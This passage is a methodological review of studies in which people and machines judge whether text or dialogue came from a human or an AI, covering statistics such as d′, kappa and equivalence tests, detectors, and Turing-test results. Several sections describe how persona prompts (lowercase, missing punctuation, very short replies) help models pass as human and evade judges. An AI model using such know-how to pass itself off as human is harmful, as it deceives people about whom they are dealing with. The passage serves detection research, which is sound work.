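Judges can score near chance either because the text contains nothing that reveals its origin, or because it contains many cues that they miss or take as evidence of the opposite origin. *Beyond pass or fail* calls the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout, and tries to measure them separately.

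The judges read written answers to questions about short stories, not dialogues. In each story somebody lied, spoke ironically or misunderstood something, and the volunteers and GPT models explained what a character meant or why the character acted that way. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that judges couldn't identify a source by its mistakes, and matched them into 119 human and GPT-4 pairs and 120 human and GPT-5 pairs.

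Each of the 3,824 participants saw one pair of answers, one written by a human and the other by an AI. Half had to pick the human's answer and half the AI's. Afterwards everyone rated their confidence from 1 to 100 and described how they had decided.

The researchers then measured twelve features of every answer, including length, typos, punctuation and redundancy (needless repetition). They had chosen these features from judges' own explanations. For each pair they took the difference Δ between the first and the second answer on each feature, and fitted a set of weights w:

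log-odds that the human answer came first = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w₁₂Δ₁₂

If this model is accurate, the features carry information about the source. The researchers fitted a second model of the same form to the judges' choices, which gave the weights r that people in effect attached to each feature. To compare the two, they computed

alignment = Σ wᵢrᵢ ÷ (√Σwᵢ² × √Σrᵢ²)

Alignment is 1 if people weigh the features exactly as they should and −1 if they get every one backwards. A related score, overlap, uses the same formula but ignores plus and minus signs, so it measures only whether people attend to the informative features.

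Suppose long answers point to the AI (weight −0.6) and typos point to the human (weight 0.8). A judge with weights of +0.6 and 0.8 attends to the right features, so overlap is 1. But this judge treats long answers as a sign of a human, so alignment is only −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28.

| | GPT-4 answers | GPT-5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the twelve-feature model | 98.3% | 92.5% |
| People's d′ when looking for the AI answer | 1.36 (about 75% right) | 0.77 (about 65%) |
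| People's d′ when looking for the human answer | 1.10 (about 71%) | 0.27 (about 55%) |
| Alignment when looking for the AI answer | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Alignment when looking for the human answer | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The d′ values in the table come from a formula that gives results √2 times as large as those from the forced-choice formula used so far. The approximate percentages assume a judge who doesn't favour either position, for whom z(accuracy) is half the d′ value.

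When GPT-5 wrote the synthetic answer, people who looked for the human answer were right only about 55% of the time, but a weighted sum of twelve simple features found it 92.5% of the time. The text therefore contained usable cues that most people missed. Machine judges also did better than people, and GPT-5 itself reached a d′ of about 2 under both instructions.

Part of the decline from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from the text, because the twelve features separated GPT-5's answers from human ones slightly less well. Judges also seem to have used an outdated rule. GPT-4's answers were longer than human ones, so judges were right to treat length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers no longer differed much in length, but they had denser punctuation and fewer typos. Judges made little use of these differences and still gave considerable weight to length.

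This fits the argument about worn-out cues, except that here the cue disappeared as a by-product of a new version, without anyone telling the model to imitate people. The gap between 55% and 92.5% also may not carry over to a Turing test, since a persona prompt that asks for lowercase, typos and little punctuation would remove some of the features that let judges identify GPT-5.

The twelve-feature model is better for showing that the answers differ than for showing that they don't. If it had failed to tell them apart, they might still have differed in something the researchers didn't measure.

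When GPT-4 itself was the judge, it correctly associated length with AI if asked to find the AI answer, but wrongly associated length with humans if the task was to find the human one. Its d′ fell to −1.11 in the second task.

People never reversed the cue, but the instruction affected them too. With GPT-5, they were about ten percentage points better at finding the AI answer than the human one, even though the two tasks are logically the same when there are only two answers. They may have a clearer idea of how an AI writes than of how people write. Jones and Bergen's three-party test asked interrogators which witness was human, which may be the harder question, but nobody has compared the two wordings in live conversation.

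### Do judges know why they decided, and when they are right?

*Beyond pass or fail* tested whether people can name the cues they use by comparing the cues judges gave in their written explanations with the weights that predicted their choices. GPT-4o coded every explanation for the twelve features and for whether the judge took each as a sign of a human or an AI. Two of the researchers checked about a tenth of the explanations by hand and mostly agreed with the coding.

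With GPT-4's answers, people's explanations matched their choices fairly well, with alignments of 0.64 and 0.62 under the two instructions. With GPT-5's answers, the features named by people looking for the AI answer overlapped with the features that predicted their choices no more than expected by chance. Yet these people did better than those looking for the human answer, so they seem to have responded to something they couldn't put into words, which is perhaps what interrogators mean when they say they can just tell.

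GPT-5 was an accurate judge, but its explanations often didn't match how it chose. For example, it listed detail and readability as signs of an AI but used them as signs of a human when choosing. People were much less accurate but described their use of the features better. Each person made only one choice, and the researchers averaged the explanations within each condition, so the results can't show whether any particular person knew what had swayed them.

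Judges can have reasons for a verdict without knowing how likely it is to be right. *Beyond pass or fail* collected confidence ratings but does not report whether more confident judges were more accurate. The two-party test gives some evidence on this. With ELIZA, more confident interrogators were more often right. The relationship was weaker with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it reversed with human witnesses, whom more confident interrogators were more likely to mistake for machines.

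Interrogators who called GPT-4 human were 73% confident on average. Jones and Bergen take this as evidence that they weren't guessing at random, though it at least shows that they didn't feel they were guessing. At the end of the three-party test, participants estimated their own accuracy. Undergraduates who thought they had done well usually had, but Prolific workers' estimates had no such relationship to their results.

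In UC San Diego's account of the research, Jones concludes that people should be much less confident that a stranger online is human. This is sensible, but general suspicion shifts only a judge's response bias, so it wouldn't make anyone better at telling people from machines.

### Can people learn to do better?

Frequent chatbot use didn't reliably help interrogators in the live tests. In the study of written answers, it helped people who were looking for GPT-5's answer, but it made no clear difference for GPT-4's answers, and none for GPT-5's when people were looking for the human one. The frequent users who were looking for GPT-5's answer relied less on length and more on punctuation and typos, as one would expect if they were used to how current models write. However, this is one positive result among several comparisons, and people who choose to use chatbots daily may differ from others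 in many ways.

Practice at the task itself has a slightly better record, since accuracy rose with practice in both the public test and the displaced one. In the public test, one GPT-4 prompt passed 43% of the time with first-time players and, by subtraction, about 28% of the time with people who had played before, which suggests that players learn to catch this kind of machine.

For the best prompt, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* reports a pass rate of 51% in interrogators' first games and 50% overall. The two figures could hardly differ, because 709 of the 855 games were first games. The pass rate in the remaining 146 works out to about 44%, which suggests that interrogators may have improved modestly with practice. With so few games, the difference could also be chance, or people who were good at the game may have been more inclined to keep playing.

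None of these experiments was designed to train participants. Those in the three-party test received no feedback between rounds, so someone with a mistaken rule about slang could apply it four times without learning it was wrong. Jones and Bergen include practice with feedback in their suggestions for future studies.

The strongest evidence that some people can tell AI text from human text comes from studying articles, not dialogues. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles and say whether a human or an AI had written each. Those who often used language models for writing were very good at this without special training. The majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one article, and they did well even when the researchers had tried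 to disguise the AI's style. These readers relied partly on words that models overuse and partly on broader qualities like originality and formality.

A majority vote makes individual judges look more accurate than they are. If five judges were each right 93% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be wrong about once in 300 articles. But 93% is still far above what ordinary interrogators have achieved against a model with a good persona. The experts' success also suggests why the surveys in Turing tests found so little. Those surveys asked how often people talked to chatbots, which includes asking for recipes. Russell and colleagues' experts used models to write, so they had presumably read a lot of machine prose with some attention to how it was put together.

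No known study has shown the same skill for dialogues. An article has hundreds of words of continuous prose in which a model's characteristic words and constructions can accumulate. Witnesses in Jones and Bergen's tests could send no more than 300 characters at a time, and the 2024 prompt instructed GPT-4 to keep most messages under 30. However, an expert in a live conversation could ask questions, unlike a reader of articles.

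Zhu and colleagues probably came closest to testing experts on dialogues. Their judges knew the simulators well but did little better than chance against the final version. Those judges had to work quickly, though, and nobody has yet tested Russell and colleagues' experts on the same kind of material without time pressure.

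## Do judges agree with one another, and what does a score near 50% show?

Judges will be right about half the time if they all guess, if they each follow their own rule that has nothing to do with who wrote the dialogue, or if they all follow the same useless rule. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, but agreement between judges can help, because people who share a rule tend to pick out the same dialogues.

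### Measuring agreement

The plain share of items on which two judges agree can be misleading, since people with the same leaning often agree by accident. Suppose two judges each answer "human" 75% of the time without paying any attention to the dialogue. Both will say "human" about 56.25% of the time (0.75 × 0.75) and both will say "AI" about 6.25% of the time (0.25 × 0.25), so they agree on 62.5% of items by chance. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

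κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two judges actually agree on 65% of items, κ is 0.025 ÷ 0.375, or about 0.07. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

The correction for chance agreement can be large when judges give one answer far more often than the other. Two judges who each answer "human" 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so even 92% agreement gives a κ of only 0.16. This makes it risky to compare κ between studies whose judges differed greatly in how often they answered "human".

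Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for any number of judges. For each item, it calculates the share of all possible pairs of judges that agree. If two judges say "human" and a third says "AI", one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores one third. The observed agreement is the average of these scores. To calculate the chance agreement, the formula pools the answers for all items, squares the share of each type of answer, and adds the squares.

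Kendall's W measures agreement between judges who rank several simulators:

W = 12S ÷ (m² × (n³ − n))

Here m is the number of judges and n the number of simulators. To find S, researchers add up the ranks each simulator received, subtract the average total from each total, and sum the squares of the differences. If four judges rank four simulators identically, the totals are 4, 8, 12 and 16, S is 80 and W is 1. When judges answer at random, W averages 1/m, which is 0.25 for four judges, whereas κ averages zero.

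### Real students and simulated ones

Ai and Litman (2008), in *Assessing Dialog System User Simulation Evaluation Measures Using Human Judges*, studied how well judges agree with one another, using transcripts from ITSPOKE, a program that tutors students in physics by voice. They built three simulated students from 100 dialogues between the program and 20 college students. Each simulated student could only choose from answers that real students had given, as the speech recogniser had transcribed them.

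The random model picked any student answer, whatever the tutor had asked. The correctness model picked an answer to the tutor's question, and was correct as often as real students were on average. The cluster model also accounted for learning by adjusting the chance of a correct answer based on how the simulated student had done on the previous question about the same topic.

Thirty college students who had taken a physics course read 180 dialogues, 45 from real students and 45 from each model. Two of them read each dialogue and rated on a five-point scale whether the student was a human or a computer. Ai and Litman then merged "definitely" with "probably", which left three answers: computer, can't tell and human.

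The two judges gave the same answer for 35.0% of the dialogues. Their answers would have matched 33.5% of the time by chance, so κ was 0.022. Agreement was low partly because judges answered "can't tell" 29% of the time, and rarely for the same dialogue. In the 87 dialogues where neither judge answered "can't tell", they agreed 60% of the time, which gives a κ of about 0.18, still a low value.

The same people agreed better on narrower questions. They rated whether each student answer was relevant, clear and about as informative as it should be, and their agreement (κ) was between 0.37 and 0.41. They often agreed that an answer didn't fit the question, but not on whether that meant the student was a computer. Their comments suggest some reasons for this disagreement. About 16% thought that humans give longer answers, and 9% thought that only a human would admit to not knowing something. Others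 found some dialogues too short to judge, or complained that the student mostly said one or two words.

| Student | Called human | Can't tell | Called a computer | Judge would like this student as a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 48.9% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 50.0% |
| Cluster model | 43.3% | 31.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% |
| Correctness model | 41.1% | 26.7% | 32.2% | 37.8% |
| Random model | 20.0% | 28.9% | 51.1% | 3.4% |

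The pooled judgments put the four kinds of student in the order Ai and Litman had predicted, but only the random model differed significantly from the others. The remaining three could have come out in six orders, so the prediction had a one in six chance of being right by luck.

Still, it shows how judges can rank simulators sensibly while judging single dialogues unreliably. Each row combines 90 answers. If these were independent, each share would have a standard error of about five percentage points. The 29-point gap between real students and the random model is far too large to be noise, but the gap of less than six points between real students and the cluster model could be noise.

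Averaging also made the ratings easier to predict. Ai and Litman could explain only 12% of the variation in judges' ratings of how human each dialogue seemed, using simple features such as the number of words per turn. But a program that learned to rank dialogues from such features put the four kinds of student in the same order as the judges did. Ai and Litman (2011) confirmed in *Assessing user simulation for dialog systems using human judges* that automatic measures could reproduce the judges' ranking, and improved the method with a feature based on how a dialogue develops over time.

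The last column of the table shows that results depend on what judges are asked. Judges called the random model human 20% of the time but wanted it as a partner only 3.4% of the time. They noticed bad answers more readily than they attributed them to a machine, as Colby and Hilf's psychiatrists had with the random version of PARRY.

Ai and Litman also cite the judges' 39.44% accuracy on the human-or-computer question as evidence that the task is hard. This figure shouldn't be compared with 50%, because it counts every "can't tell" as wrong. When judges answered "human" or "computer", they were right 55% of the time. Even that is hard to interpret, because three quarters of the students were simulated, so a judge who always answered "computer" would have been right 75% of the time.

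### When judges guess, and when they share a mistake

Low agreement is what one would expect from people who can barely do the task. Suppose that each judge in a forced choice is right with probability a, that all pairs are equally hard, and that the judges' mistakes are unrelated. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². If the real dialogue is on the left half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and the formula for κ simplifies to

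κ = (2a − 1)²

Judges who guess have a κ of 0, those who are right 60% of the time have a κ of 0.04, and those who are right 75% of the time have a κ of 0.25. A κ near zero is therefore consistent with either guessing or modest skill.

The formula gives the same κ for an accuracy of 27% as for one of 73%. Interrogators were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with a persona. By this formula, two of them would agree noticeably more often than chance (κ of about 0.21), mostly because they would make the same mistake. Judges who share a misconception can agree as much as judges who share knowledge, because agreement only measures whether they respond to the same thing.

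Accuracy and κ together can show more than either does alone. If judges are right half the time and κ is near zero, they may be guessing or each following their own rules. If κ is instead 0.6, they can't be guessing. They must agree on which dialogues look human, but that impression is unrelated to which ones are human. They might do much better if told which cue to ignore.

In the study by Rathi and colleagues, displaced judges, who read the transcripts, agreed with the original interrogators 55% of the time. The interrogators seem to have called about half of the witnesses human, which would put chance agreement at about 50% and κ at about 0.1. Some of the agreement above chance probably comes from ELIZA, which both groups usually recognised as a machine. For the other witnesses, we can infer very little about the interrogator's verdict from a displaced judge's.

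Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found even less agreement in *PersonaForge*, where people tried to tell real users of an AI agent from simulated ones. Fleiss' κ was −0.04, which they take to mean annotators had no shared signal for telling the two apart. The published percentages are consistent with two annotators who each judged 16 real and 16 simulated transcripts and gave the same answer for 19 of the 32. By chance, they would have agreed on about 19.5.

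With so few transcripts, κ is uncertain by about 0.35 either way. The annotators may have had no common signal, or a moderately strong one that happened not to show. Lv and colleagues also matched the number of user turns across conditions and standardised the formatting. This prevents annotators from relying on superficial differences, but someone using the simulator normally might well notice them.

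People can agree closely about the same kind of material when they are asked a different question. When three experts scored how well AI agents had handled 60 conversations from the same project, κ was 0.81. The experts had detailed scoring guides, and their version of κ gives partial credit for near misses, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a gap this large suggests that the low agreement comes from the difficulty of judging who is human rather than from a general inability to read transcripts the same way.

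The highest agreement on realism comes from a study that couldn't test whether the judges were right. In *CoReflect*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a system for testing chatbots in which a user simulator plays characters such as an impatient senior developer. Three graduate students each rated ten of its conversations from 1 to 5. Their ratings for behavioural realism averaged 4.10, with a κ of 0.61, which by a common convention counts as substantial agreement.

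Li and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflect a shared assessment rather than random variation. This conclusion is reasonable, although with ten conversations a single changed rating could move κ by about 0.1. But the students saw no real conversations, so the result can't show that their shared idea of realism matches how people behave.

The scoring guide may have created some of the agreement. For another rating, coherence of intent, it reserved the top score for simulated users whose goals were clear and consistent throughout. The students agreed even more on this rating (κ of 0.72), and their average score was 4.53. Real users often have muddled goals and might have scored lower.

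### Agreement on which simulator is best

Zhu and colleagues used four annotators to compare four versions of their mental health simulator. For each annotator, they ranked the versions by how often each one fooled that annotator, and found a Kendall's W of 0.39 across the four rankings. They describe this as consistent agreement, and also cite a rank correlation of 0.70 from resampled data.

A W of 0.39 indicates weak agreement, equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.19 between pairs of annotators' rankings. Four annotators who ranked at random would have an average W of 0.25, and their W would be 0.39 or higher about one time in five.

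Noise would make the annotators' individual rankings differ even if all four had the same ability to spot each version, so the differences don't show that they disagreed about the simulators. Each annotator saw only 25 pairs per version, so each annotator's score for a version had a standard error of about ten percentage points. The pooled accuracies ranged only from 67% for the first version to 55% for the last.

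The pooled result is better evidence, because it rests on 100 judgments per version, but it is still imprecise. If the judgments were independent, the 55% for the final version would have a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 64%. A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, calculated so that 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. The fall from 67% to 55% could also be luck, with a p-value of about 0.08. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were really no difference.)

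### A non-significant result doesn't prove equality

Accuracy that doesn't differ significantly from 50% isn't enough to show that judges can't tell real from synthetic dialogues, although researchers often draw that conclusion. There may be no difference, or the study may have been too small to detect one. In a small enough study, accuracy won't differ significantly from 50% however poor the simulator is.

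*SWE-Together* reports that its simulated user of a coding agent had a win rate of 46%, with a 95% interval from 40.5% to 51.6%. The paper notes that the interval includes 50% and concludes that human evaluators generally can't distinguish simulated users from real ones. Expressed as the judges' accuracy, however, the same interval runs from 48.4% to 59.5%.

An accuracy of 59.5% would mean that judges have some real ability to tell synthetic dialogues from real ones. It corresponds to a d′ of about 0.34, the same as the estimate for interrogators who faced GPT-4 in the two-party test. The data in *SWE-Together* are equally compatible with perfect imitation and with a simulator about as recognisable as GPT-4 was in that test.

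In *PersonaForge*, a more extreme case, Lv and colleagues report that annotators were right 51.6% of the time (p = 0.90). The annotators correctly labelled 24 of the 32 real transcripts as human and 9 of the 32 simulated ones as AI, for a total of 33 out of 64, which matches the reported score. The p-value means that people who guessed would score at least this far from 50% about nine times in ten, not that there is a 90% chance the annotators were guessing.

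The 95% interval for 33 out of 64 runs from roughly 40% to 63%. The annotators would have needed 41 correct answers for a significant result. If they could recognise the right answer 60% of the time, they would have reached 41 only about three times in ten. So the study would most likely have found no significant difference even if a useful one existed.

Lv and colleagues also tested two weaker versions of the simulator. Annotators called the full system human 72% of the time. That fell to 66% when the researchers removed the parts of the prompt that gave each simulated user a personality, and to 62% when they invented the person first and then the task, instead of starting from a real user's question. Lv and colleagues see this as direct evidence that the personality instructions improve realism.

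If two annotators judged 16 transcripts of each kind, they answered "human" 24 times out of 32 for real users, 23 for the full system, and 21 and 20 for the weaker versions. The full system beat the weaker ones by only two or three answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample this small can't support the claim that the full system is better than the weaker versions or that it equals real users.

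An average near 50% can also hide differences that cancel out. If half the judges are right 70% of the time and the other half 30%, their overall accuracy is 50%, even though every judge is responding to a real difference between the synthetic and real dialogues. The same can happen across dialogues if judges easily recognise some simulated users but find others more human than real people. Separate results for each judge and each kind of dialogue would show this, but only with enough judgments in each group.

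### Judgments that aren't independent

The usual formula for a confidence interval treats every judgment as a fresh piece of evidence. But when one person makes many judgments, their skill or lack of it affects all of them. Statisticians often correct for this by estimating how many independent judgments would be equally informative:

effective number = number of judgments ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of judgments per judge, and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same judge. If ρ is 0, more judgments from the same judge are as informative as judgments from new judges, but if ρ is 1 they add nothing, because a judge who is right once is right every time.

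Four annotators made the 312 choices in *SWE-Together*, an average of 78 each. If their true accuracies had a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, ρ would be only 0.02, but the 312 choices would be worth about 123 independent ones. The interval for the win rate would then widen to about 37% to 55%, so the judges' accuracy could be as high as 63%. The published interval is about as wide as it would be for 312 independent judgments, so it seems to make little or no allowance for differences between annotators.

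The 156 pairs also share material. They come from 52 programming tasks, and each task's real session was paired with simulated sessions from three different coding agents. A strange request from a real user could therefore influence the verdict on all three pairs. An annotator who saw more than one pair from the same task could also identify the real session because it was the one that repeated, which would make the judges look better at recognising human behaviour than they were.

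Researchers can account for repetition by resampling whole judges and whole tasks, instead of single judgments, when they calculate an interval. But four annotators would still be a poor sample of people. It is much better to recruit many judges who each make a few judgments. Bouleimen and colleagues' study of Reddit threads had 203 participants who made about six judgments each. With the same ρ of 0.02, their 1,205 judgments would be equivalent to nearly 1,100 independent ones, before allowing for threads that several people read.

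### Obvious fakes, order and feedback

A narrow interval around 50% would still mean little if the judges weren't trying. Including some obvious fakes, as Jones and Bergen did with ELIZA, shows whether the judges can spot a fake. Ai and Litman's random model served the same purpose, and their judges spotted it. All the simulated sessions in *SWE-Together* came from one simulator, so we can't tell from the result whether the annotators would have noticed a bad one.

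Obvious fakes can also reveal which judges aren't paying attention. Researchers should decide in advance how many mistakes will exclude a judge, because otherwise they could choose the rule that gives the result they prefer. But obvious fakes can also bias judgments when judges see one item at a time, since a mediocre simulator may seem human after several absurd dialogues. Fakes of varying quality would be more informative than a single terrible one, because they would show how small a difference judges can detect. Ai and Litman's three models partly did this, but only the worst was bad enough for the judges to notice.

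Shuffling the order in a forced choice puts the real dialogue on each side equally often only on average, so in a small study it is safer to assign it to each side exactly half the time. If the real dialogue were on the left in 60% of pairs, a judge who always picked the left one would be right 60% of the time without reading either dialogue. Even with balanced positions, a judge who picks the left one whenever the choice is difficult will score closer to 50% than their ability warrants.

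The order in which judges see the simulator versions matters too, because judges may get better with practice or worse as they tire. If everyone judged the oldest version first and the newest last, tiredness alone could make the newest seem more realistic. Mixing the versions prevents this.

Zhu and colleagues gave judges feedback after every pair, which strengthens the effect of practice. This is a good way to test whether any detectable difference remains. But judges should get no feedback in a study meant to predict how an ordinary person would do, because nobody tells people online which of their guesses were right.

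When judges receive feedback, their average over all trials combines their accuracy before and after practice. A judge who was right 50% of the time in the first half and 65% in the second would average 57.5%, but the 65% is better evidence of whether the simulator still has a recognisable flaw. Researchers who give feedback should therefore report accuracy separately for early and late trials.

### Showing that two things are nearly equal

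Researchers cannot prove that judges' accuracy is exactly 50%, but they can use an equivalence test to show that it is close enough to 50% for some purpose, if they first define "close enough." Instead of assuming that judges are guessing and looking for evidence against that, as in an ordinary test, they assume that accuracy lies outside a chosen range, such as 45% to 55%, and claim equivalence only if the data rule that out. They usually check whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the range.

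For a user simulator, the margin around 50% needs both an upper and a lower limit, since accuracy well below 50% is also a defect. In a study of deception, an upper limit alone could be enough.

Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results. The upper end of the published interval for accuracy in *SWE-Together* is 59.5%. Someone who chose a margin of 40% to 60% afterwards could claim that the simulator had passed, while a margin of 45% to 55% would make the same data inconclusive. The right margin depends on how the simulator will be used. A developer who wants rough feedback on a chatbot might accept a simulator that people recognise 60% of the time, but someone who plans to replace all human testing should require a narrower margin.

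The number of judgments needed rises steeply as the margin shrinks. If judges turn out to be right exactly 50% of the time, a 95% interval excludes an accuracy of 55% when

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n) < 0.05

which requires n to be at least 385. But results vary, and even perfect guessers will score above 50% in about half of all studies. A study of 385 judgments would therefore fail to exclude 55% about half the time. To have an 80% chance of an interval that lies wholly between 45% and 55%, researchers need about 1,050 independent judgments. The standard equivalence test, with its 90% interval, needs about 860.

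| Margin around 50% | Judgments needed if the result is exactly 50% | Judgments needed for an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 97 | 263 |
| 45% to 55% | 385 | 1,051 |
| 48% to 52% | 2,401 | about 6,570 |

The table assumes 95% intervals and a simulator good enough that judges can only guess. If judges are instead right 52% of the time, a study needs about 2,200 judgments for an 80% chance that its interval excludes 55%. By comparison, *PersonaForge* appears to have had 64 judgments, Zhu and colleagues 100 for each version, and *SWE-Together* 312. The judgments were not fully independent in any of these studies.

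Collecting a thousand judgments is practical for short chats but much harder for long sessions. If a judge needs 20 minutes to read two programming sessions properly, 1,050 comparisons would take 350 hours, preferably split among a few hundred people who understand the code.

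## Can machines detect differences that people miss?

A program can judge thousands of dialogues in an afternoon, so small samples are rarely a problem in studies with machine judges. But the judgments are harder to interpret than people's, because a program may respond to differences that no person would notice and miss others that are obvious to any reader.

Researchers use two kinds of machine judge. A statistical detector analyses the wording, either by calculating how probable the words are or by applying patterns learned from labelled examples. A general language model reads the transcript and classifies it as real or synthetic, much as a person would.

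### Probabilities and learned patterns

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and mostly choosing likely ones. Its text therefore tends to be more predictable, for another language model, than a person's text. The simplest detector measures this directly:

mean log-likelihood = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Here pᵢ is the probability that the scoring model gives to token i after reading everything before it. Rathi and colleagues calculated the average log pᵢ for the witnesses in the 500 transcripts that their students read. A rule that labeled a witness an AI whenever this average was above −5.12, a typical probability of about 0.6% per token, was right 62% of the time. It classified only 47.2% of the best GPT-4 witness's transcripts correctly, because that witness's messages were about as unpredictable as people's.

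A second measure, curvature, compares a text with close variants of itself:

curvature = log-likelihood of the text − average log-likelihood of slightly altered versions

A model tends to produce wording that is more probable than close alternatives, so small changes usually make its text less probable. Curvature measures this drop in probability. People have no reason to choose wording with this property. Rathi and colleagues altered about 2% of each message, five times, and found higher average curvature for every kind of AI witness than for people. Classifying witnesses by a curvature cut-off was right 69% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the people who had conducted the conversations. But the researchers chose both cut-offs on the same transcripts they used to measure accuracy, so the accuracy figures for both cut-offs are probably a little too high.

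A classifier trained on examples labelled "human" or "AI" learns whatever differences separate them, so it doesn't require a theory of how models write. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) converted single sentences from conversations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and trained a simple classifier on them. Human judges, by contrast, read the whole conversations, which had 30 messages each.

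People correctly recognised human speakers 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time. The classifier was correct 65% and 67% of the time. Its d′ was therefore about 0.83, compared with 0.34 for people, even though it processed only one sentence at a time. Blenderbot was the easiest chatbot for the classifier to recognise but the hardest for people, so the classifier and people must have relied on different cues.

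The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it had been trained on labelled examples and the people hadn't. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on some chatbots and tested it on others, it did slightly worse than people. The classifier also beat people at recognising machine-written image captions and word associations, and in those tasks it still did better when tested on unfamiliar systems.

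### Language models as judges

In 1996 Stuart Watt proposed an inverted Turing test, in which the machine judges whether it is dealing with a person or a machine. It passes if it is right and wrong in the same cases as human judges. Watt wanted to find out whether a machine attributes minds to others as people do, so a machine that judged much better than people would suggest a different kind of intelligence.

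In 2024, Rathi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge the same 500 transcripts one at a time. GPT-3.5 was right 31.4% of the time and GPT-4 36.4%. Both recognised ELIZA every time, so they could do the task in principle. But GPT-4 labelled real people as human only 34.8% of the time and the best GPT-4 witness 70.9% of the time, a d′ of about −0.94. GPT-4 therefore detected a large difference between that witness and real people but got the labels the wrong way round, more strongly than the students had.

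GPT-4's accuracy rose to 58% when it judged 50 transcripts in series and could still see the earlier ones with its own verdicts, although nobody told it which verdicts were right. The rise is unlikely to be luck, but with 50 transcripts the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 44% to 72%, so GPT-4 may still have been guessing. Seeing many witnesses gives any judge a better idea of how much they vary, which may be enough to correct a mistaken rule.

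*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on 557 games from Jones and Bergen's three-party test, leaving out the shortest conversations. Each judge received both transcripts from a game and had to pick the human witness. The language models were prompted to ignore what the interrogator wrote.

| Judge | All pairs | AI without persona (286 pairs) | AI with persona (271 pairs) | d′, all pairs |
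|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 89.4% | – | – | 1.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% | 1.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% | 1.00 |
| Original interrogators | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | – | – | −0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | – | – | −0.36 |

The human row gives the verdicts of the original live interrogators, who could choose the questions but had to keep two chats going at once. The machine judges were given the interrogators' questions and didn't have to conduct the chats. Hager and colleagues didn't ask other people to read the pairs, so the benchmark can't show how far machines outperform human readers. Readers did worse than interrogators on the older transcripts, but they judged those one at a time, and seeing both witnesses side by side should help.

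Claude Opus 4.6 was almost always right when judging a model that had no persona prompt, but only slightly better than chance when the model played a shy student. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern. The overall figures therefore depend heavily on the mix of witnesses. If every AI in the benchmark had used the persona, both judges would have scored below 60%.

The persona prompt hardly changed GPTZero's accuracy. It told the models never to end a sentence with a full stop, never to use apostrophes in contractions, and to keep most replies under five words. These rules make a witness sound like a teenager texting, which may have misled the interrogators and the language-model judges. But a model may follow the rules more consistently than any teenager does, and its word choice can still be predictable.

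This explanation is plausible but untested. Hager and colleagues analysed the judges' errors in more detail but withheld the results so that nobody could tune a judge to the benchmark. They did show that word frequencies alone weren't enough, since a classifier based on them was right only 47% of the time. A small language model they trained on labelled pairs from the benchmark was right 78% of the time.

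Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA in all 61 of its games, but GPTZero did so in only 59%. In the full three-party test, interrogators had spotted ELIZA in 77% of games. Developers train GPTZero on the output of language models, and ELIZA doesn't write like a language model. Without ELIZA's games, GPTZero's accuracy on the benchmark works out at about 93%.

The ranking of the language models only partly follows their general ability. Newer and larger models mostly did better, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63% to 58% when it reasoned at the greatest length before answering. Extra reasoning made no clear difference for Opus 4.6. DetectGPT, the published method behind the curvature measure, was right in only 46% of pairs, so the 69% result from 2024 didn't hold for these witnesses.

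### A Turing test without human judges

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* that human judges are too unreliable to validate simulations of social media, so they used a set of measurements instead. They studied single replies rather than dialogues. Nine open models, most of them small, had to write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit as particular users would.

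The main measurement was how accurately a classifier based on BERT, an older language model often used for sorting text, told human replies from artificial ones. The researchers trained it on equal numbers of each and tested it on replies it hadn't seen. They also measured how similar in meaning each artificial reply was to the user's real one. They trained a second classifier on features that people can interpret, such as word count, emojis and sentiment, and used a word list to compare the topics and emotions in the replies.

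The BERT classifier was at least 85% accurate for every model and platform when the prompt described the user's interests and style, which is a common way to simulate someone. Pagan and colleagues then tried to make the replies harder to detect.

| Change | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding a description of the user | Little change, sometimes higher |
| Adding ten of the user's own replies | About 2 to 6 points lower |
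| Adding relevant earlier posts by the user | About 2 to 10 points lower |
| Further training on the users' replies | Varied, higher for some models |
| Writing 20 replies and keeping the one that looked most human to another classifier | Usually 5 to 10 points lower |

After all this, detection accuracy was still between 70% and 80%. Examples of a user's writing helped more than a description of it. Models not trained as assistants were harder to detect than models that were, and a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than an 8-billion-parameter one.

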